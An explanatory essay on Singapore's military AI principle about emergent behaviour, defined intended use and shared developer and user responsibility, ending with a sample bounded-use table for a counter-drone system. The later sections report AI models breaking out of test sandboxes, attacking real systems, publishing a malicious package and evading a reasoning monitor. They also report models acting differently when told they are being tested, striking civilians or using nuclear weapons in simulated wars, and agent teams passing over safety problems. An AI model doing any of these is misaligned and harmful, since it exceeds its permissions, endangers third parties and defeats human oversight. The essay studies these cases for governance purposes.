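# Emergent behaviour, intended use and shared responsibility in military AI

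## Singapore's principle and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, identify objects in camera footage, steer drones and suggest targets. Engineers train much of this software on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so it sometimes behaves in ways they did not foresee. No treaty deals specifically with military AI, but governments have published principles, which are short, non-binding statements of how they intend to build and use it. Singapore has four: Responsible, Reliable, Robust and Safe. Under "Responsible", Singapore warns of unforeseen behaviour, says every system must have a defined purpose, and sets out who is accountable for the results.

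Ng Eng Hen, then the defence minister, announced the four principles in October 2021 in his *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2021), at a technology summit in Singapore. He named them and called them "preliminary" but did not explain what they required. Singapore developed these principles in consultation with defence technologists, military planners, international lawyers and policy specialists. By May 2024 it had submitted fuller wording to the United Nations in a document on autonomous weapons. The international lawyer Rain Liivoja quotes from that submission in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a comparison of seven sets of principles. Singapore set out all four again in its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, now calling them "national principles". The *Disarmament* page of Singapore's Ministry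 of Foreign Affairs has almost the same text.

The 2025 submission sets out its "Responsible" principle in two sentences, about thirty words in all. The first reads "the risk of emergent AI behaviour must be addressed". The second adds that "AI systems must have well-defined intended uses" and that "both developers and users are responsible for the outcomes of AI systems".

The other three principles, Reliable, Robust and Safe, also each address a risk. Reliable covers errors and inaccuracies in a system's output, and calls for testing "to a level appropriate for their intended use", minimal unintended bias and consistent output. Robust covers malicious actors who exploit AI. It also calls for developers to document their work because of the "black box effect", the difficulty of seeing why a trained model produced a given output. Safe covers failures that put lives or equipment at risk, including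 the people and assets around a system as well as the platform that carries it. So Singapore treats emergent behaviour as separate from error, attack and breakdown.

### Three claims in thirty words

The principle contains three claims. The first is factual, that AI systems show emergent behaviour and that this is dangerous in military use. The second is practical, that defining a system's intended use in advance reduces the danger. The third is ethical, or possibly legal, that the people who build a system and the people who deploy it are both responsible for what happens.

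The claims about emergent behaviour, intended use and shared responsibility are not presented as following from one another, so a reader can accept one and reject the next. An engineer might agree that a swarm of drones is hard to predict but doubt that writing down its purpose helps, since doing so changes nothing in the software. A lawyer might accept that the swarm is hard to predict but question why a developer should answer for something nobody could have foreseen.

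The lawyer's worry is known in the literature as the responsibility gap. The argument is that no person can fairly be blamed for a harm if nobody could foresee or control what the system did. Emergent behaviour seems an obvious way for such a gap to arise. Singapore simply declares that there is no gap, since its rule makes no exception for unexpected behaviour. The principle's middle claim, about intended use, may make this fair. If the developer has specified what the system is for and where it works, and the user knows this, then both have had some chance to foresee problems, and a user who departs from the stated use does so knowingly. This is a charitable reconstruction, as the submission contains no such argument, but without something like it the principle's warning about emergent behaviour is unconnected to its rule about responsibility.

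### The terms, with a harbour drone

Suppose a navy buys a small drone to watch a harbour. Its camera feeds a model that draws a box around every vessel and raises an alert when one heads for a restricted zone. An operator ashore looks at the alert and decides whether to send a patrol boat.

The drone's **intended use** is the stated task, conditions, users and limits for which its makers build and test it and some authority approves it. For example, it might be intended to detect and track vessels in this harbour by day, for trained operators who check every alert, and never to select targets for weapons. The **operating envelope** is the measurable part of the intended use, such as wind below 25 knots, visibility above three kilometres and boats longer than four metres. The intended use also includes who may act on an alert, which no instrument on the drone can measure.

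**Emergent behaviour** arises from interactions between a system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings, and is hard to predict from the parts alone. Suppose six of these drones are flying together, and each follows two sensible rules, to keep clear of the others and to go where coverage is thinnest. The group could settle into a circling pattern that leaves the same stretch of water unwatched every few minutes, even though every drone is working as its designers intended and nothing in the code specifies the pattern.

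**Unexpected behaviour** is the wider class and covers anything the system does that its developers or users did not foresee. It includes the circling pattern, but also a jammed camera mount and a model that misses wooden fishing boats because its training pictures showed hardly any. Singapore's wording mentions only emergent behaviour and does not define it. The other three headings suggest a fairly strict meaning, because they already cover errors, attacks and failures. The boundary is not sharp, however, because the missed fishing boat is an output error, which puts it under Reliable, yet it surprises the operator as much as the circling does.

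A **developer** is any company or state agency that designs, trains, integrates or updates the system. The **user** is the armed force that deploys it, including the commander who authorises the flights and the operator at the screen.

An **outcome** is what happens in the world because someone used the system, whereas an output is what the system produces. The drone's output is a red box on a screen. The outcome might be a patrol boat hitting a fishing boat at dusk, which also depends on the operator's judgement, the coxswain's speed and the fisherman's unlit lamp. A rule about outputs would cover little more than the software's accuracy. Because Singapore wrote "outcomes", developers are answerable for events that other people's decisions also shape, as are users, even when those events began in somebody else's training data.

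### What "responsible" can mean

If the drone raised a false alert after sunset, causal responsibility for the collision belongs to everyone whose conduct contributed to it: the developer who collected too few pictures taken in poor light, the commander who extended the flights past the daylight limit, the operator who believed the alert, and the fisherman without a lamp. This kind of responsibility does not imply blame.

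Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and it normally requires that a person knew or should have known of the danger and had a real choice. A commander who had read the daylight limit and ignored it probably deserves blame, while an operator on a first shift whom nobody had told about the limit probably does not.

Legal responsibility means that a court or other authority can punish someone or make them pay, under conditions that depend on which law applies. According to the UN's International Law Commission, a state is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. For individuals accused of war crimes, Liivoja extrapolates a test from the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law: the conduct must violate a rule of international law, and the violation must be serious and of a kind that entails individual criminal responsibility. He admits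 that this is somewhat circular. People who fall outside that test may still be subject to national criminal law, military discipline or administrative action.

Someone is often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A government may owe the fisherman's family compensation even though nobody in the navy did anything blameworthy, and a developer who skipped necessary work may deserve blame that no court has the power to assign.

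Accountability is the duty to explain what one did and to face consequences for it. Liivoja treats it as a broader and looser term than responsibility, and finds that none of the seven documents defines either word. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons seems to use the two interchangeably.

In the causal sense, Singapore's principle would be a truism. The legal sense demands too much of a non-binding text and fits badly with the word "outcomes", because the law of armed conflict mostly concerns conduct. Attackers must aim only at lawful targets and must not attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, but a bad result does not by itself prove that they broke either rule. An example that Liivoja gives for a different purpose shows that a bad outcome need not involve any breach at all. If an AI system keeps causing friendly-fire incidents, no rule of the law of armed conflict is broken,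 because none protects soldiers from their own side. Under Singapore's wording, the system's developers and users would still be responsible.

Singaporean officials tend to emphasise accountability when they paraphrase the principle. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2024), delivered in Seoul, Ng summarised it as "Accountability for outcomes of AI systems", omitting emergent behaviour and intended use. A year later, also in Seoul, Zaqy Mohamad (2025) said in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad* that "Autonomous does not mean unaccountable" and that humans "must still own the consequences".

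Statements from 2026 take a similar line. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (2026), Ng's successor said that "no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapons system". He added that regulating too early stifles innovation, while regulating too late means confronting habits that are hard to reverse. The Singaporean newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026) reported that in June he insisted that people must stay involved even where AI automates operations and speeds up decisions. The ministry's top civil servant came closest to the principle. In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, Leong (2026) asked who is accountable "as we automate more and more", and answered in part, "Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must." Including "institutions" allows an agency or a company to be the responsible party when no single person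 is an obvious choice. Neither speech addresses the division between developers and users.

### Who develops and who uses in Singapore

In Singapore the state is often both a developer and a user of military AI. Its Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), as Ng explained in 2021, "acquires and adapts" commercial AI, robotics and data tools for military purposes. If a company trains a vision model and DSTA's engineers then retrain it on harbour footage and fit it to a drone, both the company and DSTA are developers. DSTA also helps decide what counts as adequate testing. GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* describes DSTA's work with industry and universities on ways to check AI-enabled autonomous systems.

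Singapore's armed forces also develop AI. In 2024 they opened an AI centre to develop AI, cloud computing and 5G technology. Their fourth service, the Digital and Intelligence Service, was formed in 2022 and is responsible for making the most of AI across military operations, as Ng told a roundtable on AI among allies in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2025). He also mentioned a joint laboratory with France, which the National University of Singapore leads together with the CNRS, France's national research centre. If the harbour drone used a method from that laboratory, its developers would include academics in two countries.

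DSTA and the navy are arms of one state, so holding "both" responsible for the collision makes little difference to a claim against Singapore by a foreign government or an injured fisherman. Inside the state, how responsibility is divided between them matters a good deal because it affects who investigates, whose budget pays and whose career suffers. It also matters when a private company supplies DSTA, since the company can be sued or dropped.

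### How other governments word it

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel to the US defence secretary, had already made a similar demand. Its *AI Principles*, written after a year of hearings and consultations, recommended that military AI have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" and that testers examine each system within that domain throughout its life. One reason the board gave was that too little was known about how such systems would interact with one another and with older equipment, which is close to Singapore's worry about emergence.

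The five principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 refer to "explicit, well-defined uses" instead of a domain. A domain naturally includes conditions such as place, weather and opponent, whereas a list of uses can consist of tasks alone, though the change may be only editorial. The Defense Innovation Board had wanted humans to remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the 2020 text, as Liivoja quotes it, covers only "development, deployment, and use". It also places that responsibility on the department's own personnel, which leaves out contractors. Singapore's wording includes outcomes, and its "developers" need not work for the state.

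Britain's 2022 principles also cover results. They say that human responsibility "must be clearly established, ensuring accountability for their outcomes", but the passage does not say whose responsibility it is. NATO's 2021 strategy says that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability", and separately asks for well-defined use cases. The 2023 Political Declaration, an American initiative that Singapore and roughly sixty other states have endorsed, calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" but says only that military use of AI "needs to be accountable". In February 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) promised to promote accountable and responsible use and to share information and lessons, in what Zaqy Mohamad called their first statement on military AI. India told a UN meeting in June 2026 that responsibility for decisions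 on force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. This wording is now common, and it does not specify which people are responsible.

Singapore puts defined use in its principle on responsibility, whereas the US, NATO and the Political Declaration treat it as part of reliability, something for engineers to specify and test. In Singapore's version, a system's defined use therefore matters for assigning blame as well as for judging performance.

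Singapore's four principles also lack an equivalent of "Governable", Washington's main answer to surprising behaviour. That principle holds that people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves, and NATO and the Political Declaration have similar provisions. Singapore's armed forces may well insist on an off switch in practice, but the written principles address emergent behaviour through a boundary set beforehand. Such a boundary does not help much when six drones unexpectedly start circling while still within it, in daylight, good weather and the right harbour.

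### What the wording leaves open

The sentence does not specify who draws that boundary. DSTA might define the drone's intended use by what it has tested, or the navy might define it by what it needs. If the navy can add night flights just by signing off on them, the limit restrains only the developer. If the developer alone decides, it can protect itself by defining the use so narrowly that almost every real mission falls outside it and every accident becomes the user's fault.

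How narrow the intended use must be is just as uncertain. "Maritime security" could count as an intended use, and so could "detect boats over four metres long, by day, in the eastern anchorage", but only the second is specific enough for a tester to know what to test or a commander to know when to keep the drone on the ground. The Reliable principle bases the level of testing on the intended use, so a vague use weakens that principle too. The extreme case is a contract that allows any lawful use, which hardly defines a use at all. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy favours such contracts.

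The word "both" could mean that each party answers for the whole outcome, that each answers for a share of it, or that each answers only for its own conduct. The first reading is best for the injured fisherman's family, since they could turn to whichever party is able to pay. A supplier negotiating a contract would push for the third. The text fits all three readings, and it doesn't explain how to work out shares under the second.

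The principles do not specify an inspector, an enforcement procedure or a penalty. A weapons review, the legal check that a state makes before it adopts a weapon, might never cover an unarmed surveillance drone. There is also no international body to enforce the principles. The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as a possible route to a permanent forum, though a difficult one because existing initiatives are fragmented and the great powers are reluctant. Singapore has said it would look favourably on a UN working group open to all states. For now, Singapore's own defence ministry, which oversees both DSTA and the armed forces, is presumably responsible for checking compliance with the principle.

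## How military AI systems produce behaviour nobody specified

Interaction between units, as with the circling harbour drones, is only one source of unexpected behaviour. A system that has learned a rule from examples can behave unexpectedly when it encounters something unlike them. A search for the best-scoring strategy can find one that no person would have chosen. A language model that works through many steps, or alongside copies of itself, can produce a result that no one would have expected from any single step. Not all of this behaviour is emergent in the strict sense, and whether it is affects who deserves blame.

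### Many units acting at once

Each drone in a swarm reacts to its neighbours, and they react to it. In the harbour, one drone flies to the area with the thinnest coverage, which leaves thin coverage behind it. Another drone heads there to fill in, but it has to swing wide to avoid its neighbour, and the detour opens a new gap. This cycle may stop or continue indefinitely, depending on factors such as how often the drones share their positions and how far apart they must stay. Five drones might settle into position, while adding a sixth might keep the group circling. Testing one drone alone can't reveal this behaviour, because it has no neighbours to react to.

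In 2020, researchers used a method developed with Swiss government support to assess the ethical risks of four robotic systems, and had to ask how to account for emergent behaviour. Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen describes this in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*. He does not think emergence makes swarms unacceptable. He thinks a swarm can become more reliable as a whole while its individual drones become less predictable. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a drone made by Halcon whose units coordinate with one another. Nobody can predict what each drone will do, which makes the swarm harder to defend against and so more likely to reach its objective.

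Some of the reliability of a large group needs no coordination at all. Suppose a mission uses 20 drones, each succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever happens to the others, and 12 successes are enough. On average 16 succeed, so the mission can lose another four and still work. The probability of at least 12 successes is

$$P(X \ge 12)=\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{20-k}\approx 0.99$$

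Drones that each fail one time in five make up a group that fails about one time in a hundred.

This is redundancy, not emergence, because anyone who knows the figure for one drone can calculate the figure for twenty. The 99% also depends on each drone having the same chance of success "whatever happens to the others". If all twenty carry the same software, and the one failure in five comes from a bug that affects them all on the same day, the mission succeeds 80% of the time and the spare drones add nothing. Even a much rarer shared fault matters. If a bad map update grounds the whole group on 5% of missions, while the remaining failures stay independent and each drone still succeeds 80% of the time overall, the mission fails about one time in twenty. That is five times as often as before, and nobody could detect the change from the success rate of a single drone.

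Trusilo's claim goes beyond this arithmetic, because a coordinating swarm is designed so that each drone's success depends on the others. If the others take over a lost drone's task, the group can do better than the formula predicts, but if they crowd into the gap and collide, it will do worse. He gives no measurements, so his claim is something to test for in a particular swarm. He also counts a swarm as reliable if it achieves its objective. By that standard, a swarm could be reliable even if one of its drones hit a fisherman on the way, though the fisherman's safety depends on that drone's behaviour rather than the group's average.

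### Learned rules and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers train a vision model by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. The model learns a rule that fits these examples, but many other rules would fit them equally well and label other pictures differently. Engineers therefore cannot tell from a good score on the examples which rule the model has learned. If every boat in the harbour pictures trails a white wake, the model may have learned to detect boats or to detect wakes. Both rules would score equally well on those pictures, but a model that detects wakes would miss a boat drifting with its engine off.

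A typical classifier also has a fixed list of labels and divides its confidence among them. If the labels are "ferry", "patrol boat" and "fishing boat" and the camera passes over a floating jetty, the output may well be "ferry, 90%", because no other label fits better. The percentage compares the labels with one another and doesn't measure whether the training pictures contained anything similar. On the operator's screen, the jetty looks like any other confident detection.

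Britain's Ministry of Defence warns, in a passage that Trusilo quotes, that some AI systems may behave unpredictably "particularly in new or complex environments". Such environments are common in war, because smoke, damage and bad weather alter conditions and opponents have good reason to alter them deliberately. For example, once smugglers work out what the harbour model recognises, they will cover their boats or tow them.

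Most failures of this type are not emergent in the strict sense, because an engineer can reproduce the error at a desk with one drone and one photograph of the drifting boat. The hard part is thinking to test that photograph before a drone encounters the boat in the field.

### Strategies found by optimisation

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Expert commentators thought its thirty-seventh move in the second game looked like a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was one in 10,000. Analysts later considered it the move that won the game. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to have it too.

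An optimiser finds such moves by trying options, scoring the results and keeping whatever scores higher, at a speed no person can match. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned from 4.9 million games against itself, and a move lost no points for looking odd. The result also depends on what the score omits. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. That does no harm in Go, but a military planning tool whose score counts bridges captured and ignores the fuel left afterwards may well use all the fuel.

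Simpson's military example is a series of simulated dogfights in which an AI pilot beat a human 5–0. The AI strongly preferred to fire while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Human pilots try to get behind their opponent, because a head-on pass is extremely dangerous and leaves only a split second to shoot and avoid a collision. Air forces forbid it in training. Simpson notes that how well the simulation predicts real air combat is a separate question.

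He is more interested in headquarters, where software would recommend a plan and a commander would decide whether to adopt it. The software might recommend sending a tank through a town where standard tactics call for infantry on foot, because tanks are vulnerable in streets. The recommendation may be based on good intelligence that the town is almost empty of enemy infantry, and on the tank's ability to break up defences on the far side before the enemy finishes them, but the commander cannot see this. If she refuses, she can defend the decision by every accepted standard, but it may lose her the battle. If she agrees, some of her soldiers probably run a greater risk so that others run less, and they may never find out.

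She can't judge the plan on its merits, since it is a bad plan by the only standards she has, so she has to rely on the system's record. Simpson argues that training with the software isn't enough for her to know how far to trust it, because nobody trains against the real enemy. A real enemy also adapts, so the record goes out of date.

A good overall record can also include a low success rate on strange recommendations. Suppose 90% of the system's recommendations have turned out well and 5% were strange. Ordinary recommendations could then have succeeded 94% of the time and strange ones only 20%. A commander who receives a strange recommendation needs to know how often such recommendations succeed, but a hundred exercises would give her only about five cases from which to estimate it.

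Simpson concludes that a commander who uses an approved system as directed should not be blamed for a bad result. He argues that responsibility shifts to the institutions that authorise and regulate the system, and accepts that sometimes nobody will be blameworthy. Those institutions would have a difficult task, because an army cannot refight a campaign, whereas AlphaGo's designers could check its strangest ideas over millions of games with an undisputed winner. Without a separate record for surprising advice, an authority that approves the system knows little more about the tank in the town than the commander does, and it is hard to fault the commander for sending the infantry.

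### Language models in war games

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, picking each from the continuations that its training has made likely. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and feeding the results of each action back in as the next input. An odd choice at one step therefore becomes part of the input to the next. Armed forces want such agents for planning. The American programme Thunderforge, for instance, uses language models to draft operation plans and test them in automated war games.

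Research on how AI models behave in conflicts began with simulations of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes the best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which every model tested escalated at first and most of them occasionally produced violent or nuclear outliers. Later experiments have looked at narrower questions.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether language models would target civilians. He ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six anonymous countries through 14 turns of an air conflict and chose three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. The model ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two-thirds of the LLaMA runs, a third of the GPT-4o runs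 and a sixth of the Gemini runs.

The three models averaged 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9 strikes on civilians per run. These strikes were rare, since a run has room for 252 actions, but they came in clusters. Dividing each average by the share of runs with any such strike gives roughly five strikes per affected run for all three models. A first attack on civilians may have made further attacks more likely, though a few runs that were violent from the start would produce the same figure. The expected toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose over time, from 16.5 casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

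Drinkall cautions that half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. He also notes that he derived each casualty value from only three historical cases and had no human players for comparison.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did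 to imitate accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender.

GPT-5.2's results are the most useful for anyone who has to approve a system. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to both rivals. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won most of its matches. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, a tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have described the model as restrained and rather passive, and might not have thought to list "no deadlines" among its operating conditions.

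*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger experiment that tested single answers instead of whole games. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also works on Thunderforge. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the framing to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Actual use stayed below 2% for every model.

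The variation between repeated runs is more troubling than the averages. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model did so on 42% of the prompts. Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes the software sample among likely answers, which a developer can turn down. But an officer who asks only once sees one answer and cannot know what other runs would have recommended.

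Models' recommendations can also change with the country they advise and the language of the prompt. When the prompt named North Korea as the country to advise, models chose nuclear options 31% of the time, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries do have different nuclear doctrines. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, fixed the earlier moves of a board-game crisis so that only the language of the prompt varied in the final round. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some of the nine models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If a developer tests a planning aid in English for an ally that works in Japanese, the results may not show how it will behave in use.

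Testing a model can change its behaviour. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost were each either high or low. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in all 20 models. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on the answers of 17 models. With it, the chance of success had the most influence for eight models, and civilian deaths did for the other 12.

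Few real tests would be labelled so explicitly as tests, and Chupilkin does not infer that any model was being deceptive. The finding still complicates approval, because an authority that approves a system on its test results assumes that the system will follow the same rule in service.

None of these experiments used the software that armed forces deploy, which has its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that systems configured this way may behave differently and need their own evaluations. Still, the experiments show that it is unsafe to assume a model will behave the same way when conditions change, even if only the deadline or the language changes.

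### Teams of agents

A planning staff might use several agents at once, one to summarise intelligence, one to plan routes and one to match weapons to targets, but developers usually test models individually. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared a single agent with a team built from the same model. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested. The tasks were civilian, but military headquarters divide work in a similar way.

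In the main task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both was impossible, because catching that many cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, so the agents had to decide which goal to prioritise. In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager split it into eight modules and assigned each to a coding agent.

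With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and close to zero for two less capable models. More capable models did not have larger gaps in every task. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' teams fell short by 12 to 17 points.

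To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled software, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, which accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. When agents in teams did notice a problem, they were more likely to pass it on, explain it away or ignore it, because it lay outside the module they had to write. Psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility. On the recommender task, this explanation held clearly for only one model, so it is probably incomplete.

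Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent was responsible for ensuring they were met, with the authority to change any agent's module. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to emergence in the strict sense, because the same model did better alone, each agent stayed within its instructions, and the harm appeared only in the assembled product. For a military buyer, a good safety report on a single model is therefore weak evidence that eight agents working together will be safe.

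### Models under test that entered real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, on OpenAI's internal systems.

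Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts limited where the models could look.

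In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In another run, an internal research model broke into a real company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

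Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. At first it judged the cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. For a later assessment, its researchers reran the Mythos 5 episode from intermediate points, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It also found that a monitoring tool that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the tool to conclude that nothing was real.

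Misconfiguration cannot explain every such case. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers had deliberately provided access. All these models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. No armed force was involved, but a military test could easily have the same conditions: a capable agent, an aggressive task, no stated limits and staff who are mistaken about what the network can reach.

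### Emergence, faults and bad data

An investigator can sort most unexpected behaviour by asking whether every component met its specification and whether the inputs were accurate. If a component did not meet its specification, the cause is a plain fault. The harbour drone's jammed camera mount is an example. So is the model that misses wooden fishing boats, if its specification covers fishing boats. If it doesn't, the fault is in the specification.

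Sometimes the components work properly but the input is false. Suppose the drone's chart still shows last year's restricted zone. The model correctly detects a boat and compares its course with the chart, then raises an alert about a vessel that is doing nothing wrong. Retraining the model would not help, because the error is in the chart. Stale target data, of the kind at issue in the Minab school strike, is another example of this problem.

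Behaviour is emergent when the components pass their tests and the inputs are accurate, but the combination still does something that nobody could readily have predicted from the parts. The circling drones fit this definition, and the sepsis teams probably do too. An optimiser's strange plan is harder to classify, because the cause may just be that someone wrote the wrong scoring rule, which is an ordinary design mistake. A language model that gives different answers to the same question doesn't fit either category well, since it is designed to sample among possible answers.

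How an accident is classified affects who comes under scrutiny. If a part was faulty, attention turns to whoever built, tested or maintained it, since they could have found the fault by examining that part alone. If the data was bad, attention turns to whoever supplied it or should have checked it, often the armed force itself. If the behaviour was emergent, no component is defective, so blame has to rest on a less tangible failure, such as not testing the units together or not limiting where they could operate. A responsibility gap is also easiest to claim in this last case, so everyone involved in an accident has some reason to call it emergent.

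Real cases mix these causes, as the PyPI incident did. The open network connection was a fault, the statement that there was no internet was a false input, and the persistence of the attack came from the model. The package would not have reached the public without the open connection, but the connection did not make the model upload it. In a military inquiry, the developer would stress the network and the user would stress the model, and both could cite the same transcript. Anyone who calls a harm emergent should have to show that the parts passed their tests and that the data was right, which requires records of both.

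## Writing an intended use so that it rules things out

Singapore asks for well-defined uses but does not list what a definition must contain. At a minimum, readers of the definition should be able to look at a situation and decide whether the system may operate in it. A definition such as "maritime security" does not let them do this. A usable statement has separate entries, each of which keeps the system away from some source of unexpected behaviour.

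### What each entry keeps out

A system's task and permitted outputs limit the strange strategies it can produce. AlphaGo could surprise people by where it placed a stone, but it could only place stones. Similarly, planning software that may only rank routes for supply trucks cannot recommend sending a tank through a town.

An intended use can rule out unfamiliar inputs by listing the foreseeable ones. The list includes the sensors and software versions and, for a language model, the language of the prompts and the time pressure. Time pressure matters because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's games with deadlines than in those without.

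Specifying target types narrows what the system should respond to, but the restriction works only as well as the model has learned to recognise those types. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, gives the example of a model trained to recognise fighters with rifles that learns to pick out anyone holding something long and thin, including a civilian with an umbrella or crutches. Drafters should therefore name the likely look-alikes as well as the targets, so that testers know to try them.

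An intended use should specify place and weather, because they determine what the sensors pick up and how closely it resembles the training images. It should limit duration, because errors can build up from one step to the next. An entry on communications should cover late or missing data. For a group of drones, the intended use should also state how many may fly together.

Operator training and required human decisions affect what results from the system's output. Forbidden uses cover foreseeable misuse that every other entry would allow, such as pointing the harbour drone's camera at a protest on the quay on a clear, calm day.

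All these entries keep the system out of situations where someone expects trouble. Stopping conditions also guard against surprises within the permitted limits, because they describe a symptom, whatever its cause. A rule that grounds the six harbour drones when any stretch of water goes unwatched for two minutes would have caught their circling, even though nobody foresaw it. It would not catch a symptom that nobody had thought to measure.

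### From "detect threats to the base" to a bounded use

Suppose an air base buys a counter-drone system with a radar, four cameras and a jammer, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The purchase order states its use as "detect threats to the base". A threat could be a drone, a lorry or a photographer with a long lens, and the phrase doesn't specify when the system works or whether anyone may jam anything based on its output. A bounded version might read as follows, with invented figures where a real team would use figures from trials.

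| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect and track small drones approaching the base, and advise an operator whether to jam each one |
| Inputs | The base's own radar and four cameras, with the approved software version |
| Outputs | A track; a label of "drone", "bird" or "unknown"; a recommendation to jam or not |
| Target types | Uncrewed aircraft 30 cm to 3 m wide, flying at up to 120 km/h, no more than five at once |
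| Place | Within 3 km of the control tower and below 300 m |
| Duration | Up to 12 hours, then a calibration check; approval lapses after a year or at any software update |
| Weather | Wind below 40 km/h, rain below 5 mm an hour, visibility above 2 km |
| Communications | All sensors connected, with a delay of less than half a second |
| Operators | Two on duty, each with 40 hours of training on this version |
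| Human decisions | An operator confirms the object on camera, and the duty officer approves each use of the jammer |
| Forbidden uses | Aiming guns or missiles; tracking people; jamming an aircraft that has permission to fly |
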